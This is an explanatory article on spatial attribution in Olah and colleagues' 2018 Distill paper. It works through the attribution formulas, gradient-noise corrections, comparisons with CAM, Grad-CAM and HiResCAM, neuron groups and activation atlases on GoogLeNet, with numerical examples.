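# Spatial attribution in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (Distill, 2018)

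## The network and the two methods the article combined

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. It has many hidden layers between input and output, full of numbers that have no obvious meaning to a person. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers stand for and how they lead to the output. Spatial attribution, one of its methods, estimates how much each position in a hidden layer contributed to a later layer or to a category's score.

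Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) presented the method in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published on 6 March 2018 in Distill, a volunteer-run online journal for interactive articles. Chris Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan wrote the text, and their co-authors were Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev. Distill's editors put the journal on hiatus in July 2021 because they were burning out (Distill, 2021).

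Olah and his co-authors argued that machine learning researchers had built good methods for looking inside networks but studied each one separately, while specialists in human-computer interaction had built interfaces without engaging deeply with those methods. They therefore combined existing methods and explored what the combinations could show a user. The two methods most relevant here are feature visualization, which produces a picture of what a neuron responds to, and attribution, which estimates how that response affected the network's output.

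The first method, feature visualization, was already well developed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) had shown in *Feature Visualization* that neurons in the middle of a network respond to recognizable things. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) acknowledged, in a Google announcement also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, that this earlier work left out how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Attribution was meant to show that connection.

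### GoogLeNet and its layers

Every demonstration in the article uses GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described the network in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They built it for that year's ImageNet competition, where it set a new state of the art in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with trainable weights.

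Most of those layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the grid of numbers it receives and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the numbers under the filter. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the picture. A filter applied across the whole grid is called a channel, and its output at one position is called an activation. GoogLeNet replaces negative outputs with zero, so its activations are never negative.

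From the third stage on, the network consists of nine "Inception modules". Each applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling branch in parallel, then stacks their outputs into one list of channels. Szegedy and colleagues labelled the modules 3a to 5b, and Olah and colleagues call the modules' outputs mixed3a to mixed5b. After 3b and again after 4e, a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, halving the grid's height and width. The sizes below come from the 2014 paper, and the descriptions come from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which has a picture for every channel.

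| Layer | Grid | Channels | What the channels respond to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | simple local textures |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | more complex textures, still local |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | complex patterns, first parts of objects |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | object parts with some context, such as trees against sky |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
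| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | particular animal snouts; some mixtures of unrelated things |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | individual species, complex textures |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | specific objects, in pictures that are harder to read |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | mostly collages without a clear subject |

From the first row to the last, the number of channels quadruples while the number of positions falls from 784 to 49, so location gets coarser. Neighboring cells are 8 pixels apart in the photograph at mixed3a and 32 pixels apart at mixed5b, though the region that can influence a cell is larger than this spacing. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over the grid, which leaves 1,024 numbers. A final linear layer turns these into 1,000 logits, the scores for the classes, and a softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

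Olah and colleagues picture the output of any of these layers as a cube. Two of its axes are the height and width of the grid, and the third is the channels. For mixed4d, the cube holds 14 × 14 × 528 activations, a little over 103,000 numbers for a single photograph.

There are three natural ways to cut the cube. A single cell is one neuron, which is one detector at one position. A flat slice contains one channel at all 196 positions and shows where in the photograph that detector fired. A column through the depth of the cube contains all 528 channels at one position. Spatial attribution uses these columns, called activation vectors, each of which contains everything the layer has computed about that part of the photograph.

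"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" used GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". The article said that the reason for this was not yet known but was being investigated, and it supplied code so that readers could try other models. GoogLeNet dates from 2014 and could be outdated, or it could make the methods look better than they would on other networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) later tested part of this concern with more than 1,900 people and nine networks. Participants saw images that strongly excite a given unit and images that weakly excite it, then picked which of two new photographs would excite it more.

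None of the eight other networks proved easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs in the comparison, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse, so a newer network would not obviously have served the article better. There is weaker support for calling GoogLeNet "unusually" easy to read. When the reference images were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

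### Feature visualization

To find out what a neuron responds to, one can search a collection of photographs for those that excite it most. Feature visualization makes a new image instead. The procedure starts from random noise. The network processes the noise, and the chosen neuron has some activation, probably a low one. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, then gives the gradient: for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) has the update in its simplest form, where $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ the neuron's activation and $\eta$ the size of the step:

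$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

In training, the images are given and the weights change. Here the weights stay frozen and the image changes.

The target can be a single neuron, a whole channel summed over its positions, or a class. For classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images by raising the logit rather than the probability, because the easiest way to make one class probable is often to suppress the others. Most of their published images target a channel, so the same motif often repeats across the whole frame.

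Without constraints, the procedure produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron responds to strongly but that never occur in photographs. These patterns are closely related to the adversarial examples that fool classifiers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suppressed them in two ways. Before each step, they shifted the image by a few pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. They also described the image by its spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of its raw pixels, which slows the formation of fine noise. They ran 2,560 steps per image.

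The researchers used optimized images instead of real photographs because, they argued, photographs mix what makes a neuron fire with what merely appears alongside it. If a detector for dogs' ears fires mostly on photographs that also contain grass, the photographs alone cannot show whether the grass matters. An optimized image contains what drives the neuron because it is generated to activate that neuron.

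A single generated image may show only part of what drives a neuron. One unit in mixed4a produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit was found to respond mostly to fur texture. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and grain. A unit in mixed4e responded to cats' faces, foxes and cars, so no single image can fairly label a neuron like that.

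Later work has been more critical of the method. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, real photographs helped people predict a unit's behaviour more than optimized images did, in every network that allowed the comparison. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) show in *VITAL* that the 2017 recipe produces worse images on newer architectures, filling the frame with repeated fragments. They instead search for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed as they are for real photographs, rather than maximizing the activation. The results are more recognizable, but they move back toward the dataset examples that optimization was supposed to improve on.

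Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticize both approaches. Optimization tends to produce images outside the range of natural ones, while a search that accepts every photograph above some threshold returns mostly examples that barely pass it. They use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to sample natural-looking images in which the feature is more active than usual. Both groups tested on networks much newer than GoogLeNet, the network for which researchers had tuned the older recipe. The criticism therefore applies more to using the article's interfaces on other models than to the pictures in the article itself.

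### Pixel saliency maps and Class Activation Mapping

A picture of what excites a neuron describes the network in general, while attribution is used to find which parts of a particular photograph were responsible for what the network did. The results are usually shown as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the image.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived the standard version from a simple case. Suppose the score for a class were just a weighted sum of the pixels. Then the size of each weight would show how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues compute this gradient with one backward pass, take its absolute value, and keep the largest of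 the three colour values at each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{c} \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

Here $S$ is the logit and $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour $c$ at row $i$, column $j$. Feature visualization uses the same kind of gradient to change the image thousands of times, whereas this method computes the gradient once and displays it.

The map shows how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, which differs from how much each pixel contributed to the score. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a pixel whose brightening would raise the score looks the same as one whose brightening would lower it. The maps still carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on class labels, and missed on 46.4 percent of the test images in the 2013 ImageNet localization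 contest when allowed five guesses per image. The winner, which was trained on boxes, missed on 29.9 percent.

Class Activation Mapping, or CAM, moves the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that networks ending the way GoogLeNet does, with an average over the grid followed by one linear layer, allow a very clean decomposition. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The map for class $c$ is

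$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y)$$

The average of $M_c$ over all positions, plus a constant offset, is exactly the logit. Each position has a definite share of the score, positive or negative, because only averaging and weighted addition lie between this layer and the logit. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the coarse map to the size of the photograph and overlay it as a heatmap.

CAM locates objects better than pixel gradients do. On GoogLeNet, with five guesses per image, boxes drawn from pixel gradients missed on 50.55 percent of validation images, and boxes from CAM missed on 43.00 percent. The comparison slightly favors CAM, because its version of GoogLeNet had its last modules removed and was retrained to produce a 14×14 grid instead of a 7×7 one.

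The decomposition holds only at the end of a network of this shape. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extended the idea to networks with other endings by replacing the final weights with gradients, but it still worked at the last convolutional layer. Several modules separate mixed4d from the logits, so attribution there requires an estimate like Grad-CAM's. Olah and colleagues multiply each activation by its gradient.

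### What the authors wanted instead

Olah and colleagues had two objections to saliency maps as people then used them. The first was to attributing a network's output to individual pixels. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, and changing the brightness or contrast alters its value without altering what the picture shows. A number for "red" at one point is also far removed from a concept such as a breed of dog. A heatmap can show that a patch near the dog's head mattered without showing whether the reason was the ear, the fur or the edge against the background.

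Their second objection is to the map as an interface. It shows one class at a time, and a user who wonders about a particular spot cannot probe it further. This is a limit of the display more than of the mathematics. Zhou and colleagues had already printed maps for the top five guesses on one photograph side by side. The map for "dome" highlighted the rounded upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. But this layout does not scale to 1,000 classes, and it does not let a user pick a spot and see which classes it supports.

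The first objection mostly doesn't apply to CAM, because its unit is a position in a hidden layer, with hundreds of channels at each position. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their own approach is similar, but they criticised CAM for projecting its result straight back onto the photograph. This discards the information about which detectors fired at each position, and feature visualization can turn those detectors into pictures. GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears alone, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Olah and colleagues could therefore ask whether the "floppy ear" detected at one position in a hidden layer mattered for "Labrador retriever", instead of asking whether the colour of a pixel did.

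## Computing how much a position contributes

Spatial attribution starts from two sets of numbers for the same photograph: the activations of a hidden layer, and the gradient of one class's logit with respect to each of those activations. Write $a_{xyk}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$. The attribution of that position to the class is

$$A_c(x,y) = \sum_k a_{xyk} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{xyk}}$$

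Each term is a detector's activation multiplied by the rate at which the logit rises with that activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives this rule only in words, in a footnote, which adds that the attribution of any combination of neurons is the dot product of its activations with the gradient. This product is usually called Input×Gradient, and Mehri (2024) writes it with the same sum over channels in *SkipPLUS*. Olah and colleagues doubted that any existing attribution method was quite right, and wrote that almost any other could replace this one in their interfaces.

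The formula comes from treating the rest of the network as linear near the present activations. If the activations change slightly, the logit changes by about the sum of each change times its gradient. Setting one position to zero changes every activation there by $-a_{xyk}$ and leaves the other positions alone, so

$$S_c(\text{position set to zero}) \approx S_c - \sum_k a_{xyk} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{xyk}}$$

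The spatial attribution is therefore a first-order estimate of how much the logit would fall if every detector at that position output zero. Zero is a reasonable baseline because GoogLeNet's activations are never negative, so a zero means the detector did not detect its feature. But the estimate can be inaccurate, because reducing an activation from 3 to zero is not a small change and the slope at 3 may not hold over that whole range.

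The estimate is exact at mixed5b, where Class Activation Mapping applies. The gradient for channel $k$ is its final weight divided by 49, the number of positions, so the formula gives the Class Activation Mapping value divided by 49.

### An example with two positions

In an invented example, a layer has two positions, A and B, and two channels, one for ears and one for fur. The class is "Labrador retriever".

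| Position | Channel | Activation | Gradient | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ear | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A | fur | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | ear | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | fur | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the products at each position gives a spatial attribution of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. A has stronger activations overall, but it contributes only a quarter as much as B because the fur detected there counts against the class. The fur channel has opposite gradients at the two positions even though it applies the same filter at both. This can happen because later layers combine each position with different surroundings.

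The ear channel at B shows how this differs from a map of gradients alone. Its gradient is 0.5, so an ear at B would raise the score. But there is no ear at B, so its contribution is zero.

Adding the same products by channel gives the channel attributions, 1.5 for ear and 1 for fur. The total is 2.5 either way. It may not equal the logit, because the later layers also add constants. Both kinds of sum can also hide cancellation. A's 0.5 comes from 1.5 for the class and 1 against it, but a position with only a weak ear activation of 1 would also get 0.5.

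At mixed4d, one backward pass from a class's logit gives all 103,488 gradients, which reduce to 196 spatial attributions. The article uses these for all 1,000 classes, which would take 1,000 backward passes per photograph. Differentiating in the other direction, from the activation vector at one position to all the logits at once, gives the same results with one pass per position, or 196 for mixed4d.

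### Attribution between hidden layers

The target can also be a position in a later hidden layer. For example, attribution can be used to estimate which parts of mixed4d contributed to what the network detected at one position in mixed5a.

A gradient is the rate of change of a single number. For a class, that number is its logit, but a position at mixed5a has a vector of 832 activations. This vector must be reduced to one number before the gradient can be computed, and the article's text does not specify how.

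The length of the vector is a natural candidate. Write $b_j$ for the activations at the later position and $\|b\| = \sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}$ for their length. By the chain rule, the attribution of an earlier position to this length is

$$\sum_k a_{xyk} \, \frac{\partial \|b\|}{\partial a_{xyk}} = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{\|b\|} \left( \sum_k a_{xyk} \, \frac{\partial b_j}{\partial a_{xyk}} \right)$$

The bracketed part is the earlier position's attribution to one channel of the later position. The fraction in front weights that channel by how strongly it fired. Adding up the later activations without weighting them might give a different answer.

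Suppose a later position has activations of 4 for "head" and 3 for "snout", so its activation vector has length 5. Position A contributes 3 to "snout" only, and position B contributes 2.5 to "head" only. If the target is the length, A's attribution is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 and B's is 2.5 × 4/5 = 2. If the target is the sum of the activations, A's is 3 and B's is 2.5. The choice of target changes which position looks more important, so a reader of a layer-to-layer map needs to know which one was used.

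Between neighboring layers, most of these attributions are exactly zero. The largest filter in an Inception module covers 5×5 positions, so a position at mixed4d depends on at most 25 of the 196 positions at mixed4c. This region grows with each additional module between the two layers. One backward pass from a later position computes its attributions to every position in the earlier layer. Mixed5a has 49 positions, so computing the attributions for all pairs of positions between mixed4d and mixed5a takes 49 passes and yields 9,604 numbers for one photograph.

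### Correcting noisy gradients

Olah and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's strided max pooling, which halves the grid, introduces a lot of noise and checkerboard patterns into the gradients. They changed the gradient in two ways to keep this noise from dominating their spatial maps. Gradients pass back through no strided pooling layers to reach mixed5a and mixed5b, one to reach mixed4a to mixed4e, and two to reach mixed3a and mixed3b.

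Max pooling outputs the largest input in each window. Raising that input slightly raises the output by the same amount, while raising any other input slightly has no effect, so the largest input gets the whole gradient. With inputs of 3 and 2.9, the 3 gets all of it, just as it would with inputs of 3 and 1, but a tiny change in the photograph could shift the whole gradient to the other input. Two neighboring positions with nearly equal activations can therefore get very different attributions.

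The article replaces this rule with one that divides the gradient in proportion to activation, so inputs of 3 and 1 receive 3/4 and 1/4 of it. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) use the same rule in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* to smooth the rough maps their own attribution method produces. They call it the "proportional redistribution rule" and credit it to earlier work.

For a single window with these two inputs, one can compare the estimates with what the output would really lose.

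| | Input of 3 | Input of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual loss if the input becomes zero | 2 | 0 |
| Activation times exact gradient | 3 | 0 |
| Activation times shared gradient | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Removing the 3 lowers the output by only 2, because the 1 then becomes the largest input. The shared gradient comes closer to this than the exact one, but it also gives some credit to the 1, even though removing the 1 would not change the output. The shared attributions also add up to only 2.5, whereas the exact ones add up to the window's output of 3.

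Sharing does not remove the checkerboard patterns, which come from the stride, the distance the window moves between one output and the next. GoogLeNet's pooling windows between modules cover 3×3 positions and move two positions at a time, so they overlap unevenly. Away from the edges, each position lies in one, two or four windows, in a pattern that repeats every two positions. If all activations were equal and each window passed back a gradient of 1, a position would receive 1/9, 2/9 or 4/9 depending only on its place in the grid.

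Strided convolutions cause a similar problem. The backward pass through such a layer inserts zeros to get from the small grid back to the larger one, which can leave periodic artifacts (Shu, 2026, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. The example applies a 2×2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16×16 image in which every pixel is 1, moving the filter two pixels at a time. It then computes the gradient of the summed outputs with respect to each pixel.

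The windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. Of the 256 pixels, 192 get a gradient of 1 and 64 get −1, in a regular pattern. The image is uniform, so the pattern can only come from the filter and its stride. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by all four weights and get a gradient of 2.

The article's text mentions canceling the checkerboard patterns but does not describe how. Herdt and colleagues report that the article used Gaussian blurring, which averages each cell with its neighbors. They preferred to remove the noise at its source, and tested three ways to do this in networks that shrink the grid with strided convolutions. They mainly wanted to see which structures a network relies on when it detects tumors in tissue scans.

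Their simplest method changes only the backward pass. It makes four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel along each axis, and averages them. In the 16×16 example, every pixel then gets 0.5. The researchers measured noise by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring cells. In an early layer of ResNet34, another image classifier, the method lowered the total variation of the gradient maps from 2.63 to 1.30.

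It is hard to know whether a map made this way still explains the original network. To investigate this, Herdt and colleagues also applied the same averaging in the forward pass and measured the modified network's accuracy. ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.3 to 53.3 percent for ResNet34, but only from 76.2 to 73.0 percent for the larger ResNet50. The smoothed gradient can therefore correspond to a network that behaves quite differently from the original, though the size of the difference varies between networks.

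Their third method replaces nearly all strided convolutions with smoother layers trained to reproduce the same outputs. On ImageNet, accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original. The total variation of the gradient maps fell by an average of 31.5 percent across the networks and layers they measured. Strictly speaking, these maps explain the replacement network, and the researchers left it to future work to check whether the maps also explain the original.

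Those tests dealt with strided convolutions. *Saliency strikes back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) studied max pooling and found that fine-grained noise in a classifier's gradients jumped at each max-pooling layer of a ResNet50. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, so the noise comes mainly from the architecture rather than from training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the noise.

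Their remedy, FORGrad, filters out all variation in the gradient above a chosen spatial frequency. To test whether this discards anything useful, the researchers used the filtered gradient to predict how small changes in the image would affect the network's output. The predictions were almost as accurate as those made with the original gradient, and clearly better than those made with a shuffled or random one. This suggests that the noise has little to do with how the network responds to small changes.

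Filtering also improved the maps on one of two benchmarks, the faithfulness score, which measures how much faster the class probability changes when one adds or removes the pixels with the highest attributions first. For Input×Gradient on ResNet50, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.26. Some improvement was to be expected, because Muzellec and colleagues had chosen the cut-off frequency to maximize this score, though on different images. Their other measure stayed at 0.36, which they explained by its bias toward fine-grained maps.

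This is decent evidence for smoothing gradients, but it concerns small changes to pixels, whereas spatial attribution estimates the effect of removing a whole position from a hidden layer. It also does not test the article's own corrections. With those corrections, the formula no longer uses the exact gradient of GoogLeNet's logit, so the result only approximates a first-order estimate. The article uses the corrections anyway to make the maps readable.

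### Comparison with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

*Grad-CAM* combines activations and gradients in a different order. It first averages each channel's gradient over all $Z$ positions and then uses that average as the channel's weight everywhere:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{xyk}}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \max\left(0, \; \sum_k \alpha_k^c \, a_{xyk}\right)$$

In the two-position example, the ear channel has an average gradient of 0.5. The fur channel has gradients of −1 and 1, which average to zero. Grad-CAM therefore gives A a value of 1.5 and B a value of 0, whereas their spatial attributions are 0.5 and 2. The order reverses because B contributes only through the fur channel, which averaging removes from the calculation.

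Grad-CAM's averaging over the whole grid largely removes any pattern that repeats every two positions, so it has less need for a checkerboard correction. In ResNet50 tests by Muzellec and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 0.31 for faithfulness, higher than Input×Gradient even after filtering, though they computed Input×Gradient at the pixels and Grad-CAM near the end of the network. Grad-CAM is less suited to the earlier layers that the article explores, because its maps distinguish between classes much less well there. It also sets negative values to zero, so it cannot show that a position counted against a class.

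Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that the averaging step sometimes makes Grad-CAM highlight places that the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the channels. This is the same sum as in spatial attribution, without the article's corrections for noise. In their experiments on a standard collection of photographs, Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and smoother areas than HiResCAM, whose maps reflected the network faithfully.

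Draelos and Carin say HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only locations the network used for its prediction. This holds at mixed5b because the products there are exact. GoogLeNet's gradients at mixed5b are the same at every position, so averaging them changes nothing, and Grad-CAM differs from HiResCAM only in dropping the negative values. At mixed4d the products are only estimates.

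## Showing attribution together with feature visualization

The attribution of a position in mixed4d does not show what the network detected there. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues therefore first gave each position a picture, then added the attributions.

### Semantic dictionaries and activation grids

The 230th number in an activation vector means nothing to a person, so a semantic dictionary replaces each channel's index with that channel's feature visualization and sorts the entries by activation. A notebook published with the article shows the four strongest entries for whichever position the user points at. Many of the pictures resemble things such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. Generating them takes a few hours on a graphics processor, but the same set can be used for every photograph.

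"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" favors pictures over written labels because words lose detail. English has no common word for the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, and a network may also learn features that nobody has a name for. For a network trained on sound, the paper suggests using audio clips instead.

A dictionary covers one position at a time. An activation grid covers the whole layer, with one generated image per position, or 196 for mixed4d. Here the optimization targets the whole activation vector instead of a single channel. Write $v_k$ for the activation of channel $k$ that the photograph produced at that position, and $h_k(z)$ for the activation that a generated image $z$ produces. The procedure looks for the image that maximizes

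$$\sum_k v_k \, h_k(z)$$

Channels that fired strongly in the photograph therefore have the most influence on the picture.

Images generated separately do not fit together well. One dog's snout may face left and the next one right, even though the two activation vectors are similar. The notebook *Activation Grids* reduces this problem by letting the images for similar vectors share part of their content. Each image also has its own full set of parameters, so it could still become any image. The grid is easier to read, but some of the resemblance between cells comes from the sharing.

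The pictures also don't show how strongly the network responded. Doubling every $v_k$ doubles the sum for every candidate image, so the best image stays the same, and a faint trace of an ear gets as vivid a picture as a clear one. To show the difference, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" scales the area of each cell by the length of its activation vector.

### Adding attribution to the grid

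A large cell in an activation grid can still be irrelevant to the class. In the two-position example, A has the longer activation vector, but B has four times the attribution. The article combines the activation grid with a heatmap of the attributions. The grid alone would draw A larger without showing that B mattered more, and the heatmap alone would highlight B without showing that the network had detected fur there.

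The interface computes the attribution from every position to all 1,000 classes, which gives each position a list of 1,000 numbers. Dimensionality reduction compresses each list to a few numbers while keeping similar lists close together, and the interface shows the results as colours over the activation grid. Positions that support similar classes get similar colours, so in a photograph of a dog and a cat, the two heads should differ in colour. Olah and colleagues describe the colours as an "information scent", a term from research on how people search for information. The colours can do little more than suggest where to look more closely, because a colour can encode only three independent numbers.

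To find out which classes a colour stands for, the user hovers over a cell, and the legend lists the classes to which that position contributes most. Hovering also overlays saliency maps on the other layers, showing the positions most strongly connected to the chosen one. A user can start from a cell in mixed5a, see which cells of mixed4d contributed to it, and look at the pictures in those cells. This largely answers the authors' second objection to saliency maps, which concerned the interface.

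### What the sums leave out

A single cell over a dog's head may contain an ear, fur and part of a snout. The cell's visualization blends these features and its attribution sums their contributions, so the user cannot tell which of them supported "Labrador retriever". "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledges that any display organized by position has this problem.

They first responded by adding up the same products by channel. The channel display shows pictures of the channels that contributed most to the output. Hovering over a channel shows where in the photograph it fired and which classes it supports. Clicking on it shows the channels in earlier layers that contributed to it and those in later layers that it supports.

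The article's opening figure uses a simpler version to compare two possible classes for one photograph. It shows feature visualizations of the mixed4d channels with high attribution to either class. A user who suspects that floppy ears determined the classification can check whether a floppy-ear channel is among them.

Channel attribution separates the concepts but loses their location. The heatmap that appears on hovering only partly restores this information, because it shows activation rather than attribution. A channel's gradient can differ between positions, so a floppy-ear channel may activate in two places but support "Labrador retriever" in only one.

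Looking at individual neurons would preserve both the concept and the location, but mixed4d has 103,488 of them. Even the 528 channels are too many to show at once, and the authors estimated that a person would need hours to go through all the channels with a slight effect on the output.

### Neuron groups

The authors' second response was to look for better units than positions or channels. Many channels fire together, and many positions contain nearly the same mixture of channels, so a small number of combinations can describe most of a layer. Matrix factorization finds such combinations. It arranges the activations of mixed4d as a table with 196 rows for positions and 528 columns for channels, and then approximates the table with a few groups. With six groups,

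$$a_{xyk} \approx \sum_{g=1}^{6} s_g(x,y) \, c_{gk}$$

Here $s_g(x,y)$ is the strength of group $g$ at each position, and $c_{gk}$ is the amount of each channel $k$ in the group. This takes 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488, and the user has only six groups to look at. Each group has a map made from $s_g$ and a generated picture made from $c_g$.

The article uses non-negative matrix factorization, which allows no negative numbers in either factor, so groups can only add to one another. This makes the approximation less efficient, but in the authors' experience the groups seem more independent and more meaningful. The authors did not measure this.

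Attribution works for groups as it does for positions:

$$A_c(g) = \sum_{x,y,k} s_g(x,y) \, c_{gk} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{xyk}}$$

A companion notebook does this for a photograph of a dog and a cat, with six groups in mixed4d. It orders the groups from left to right by where each is strongest in the photograph.

| Group | "Labrador retriever" | "tiger cat" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
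| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

The last column is the first value minus the second, calculated before rounding. This difference matters because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a group that raises both logits equally does not change how likely one animal is relative to the other.

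Groups 1 and 2, presumably parts of the dog, provide nearly all the support for "Labrador retriever" and count slightly against "tiger cat". Groups 5 and 6, on the right, are presumably parts of the cat and have the opposite effect. Group 5 mostly raises the "tiger cat" logit, while group 6 lowers the "Labrador retriever" logit by almost three times as much as it raises the "tiger cat" logit.

Group 3 counts against both "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Its value for "tiger cat" is the most negative of any group, so a map for that class alone might suggest that it shows part of the dog. It favours the dog over the cat only because it counts against the cat more strongly. It may be background or evidence for a third class, and the two columns are not enough to tell which. Group 4 supports both animals almost equally, as a feature common to dogs and cats would.

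The six values add up to 4.37 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.17 for "tiger cat", so the estimate favours the dog overall. These totals differ from the logits, partly because the six groups only approximate the activations. The notebook uses the ordinary gradient, without the article's corrections for noise. It does not check any estimate by deleting a group and rerunning the rest of the network.

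The user also has to choose the number of groups. The notebook uses six for this photograph and five for one of flowers. It fits the groups to the activations, so they describe what the network detected. A small detector with a large effect on the output could go unnoticed in a group that is mostly about something else. Olah and colleagues pointed out that one could instead fit the groups to the attributions, to show what caused the output, or to the gradient, to show what would change it.

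"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also describes an attempt to make the groups in one layer combine naturally into the groups of the next, so that a user could follow them through the network. The researchers were not confident in their method and expected later work to replace it.

### Activation atlases

Neuron groups have to be made separately for each photograph, so they give no overview of the network. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) extended the pairing of pictures and attribution to a million ImageNet photographs. They took the activation vector at one random position in each photograph and arranged the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie near each other. They divided the plane into cells and generated an image from the average vector in each cell. They labeled each cell with the class it supports most,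 according to the same linear attribution averaged over the cell's vectors.

For the class "fireboat", the atlas of mixed4d highlights separate areas for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more than "fireboat", and the water helps distinguish the two classes. The labels are less useful in early layers, where the average attributions are very small and the top classes are fairly arbitrary.

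Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to make predictions they could test. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a cell that supported the shark and looked like white teeth and a pink mouth. In the last layer, its strongest attribution was to "baseball", apparently because red stitching on a white ball looks similar. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

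The researchers tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches made the network choose the intended class for about two in five photographs, and for about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. These results are stronger evidence than a plausible-looking display, because the pictures and attributions together predicted how the network would behave. But the researchers chose the examples by hand, tested only GoogLeNet, and noted that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch.

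### Whether neurons have stable meanings

The baseball example shows a feature with two meanings. This is a problem for semantic dictionaries, which rely on a neuron meaning much the same thing in every photograph and on its picture conveying that meaning. Olah and colleagues raised this concern themselves. They had found many GoogLeNet neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning, but also "poly-semantic" ones that respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. In the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, such neurons first appear in mixed4d, the layer used in the opening figure of *Building Blocks*.

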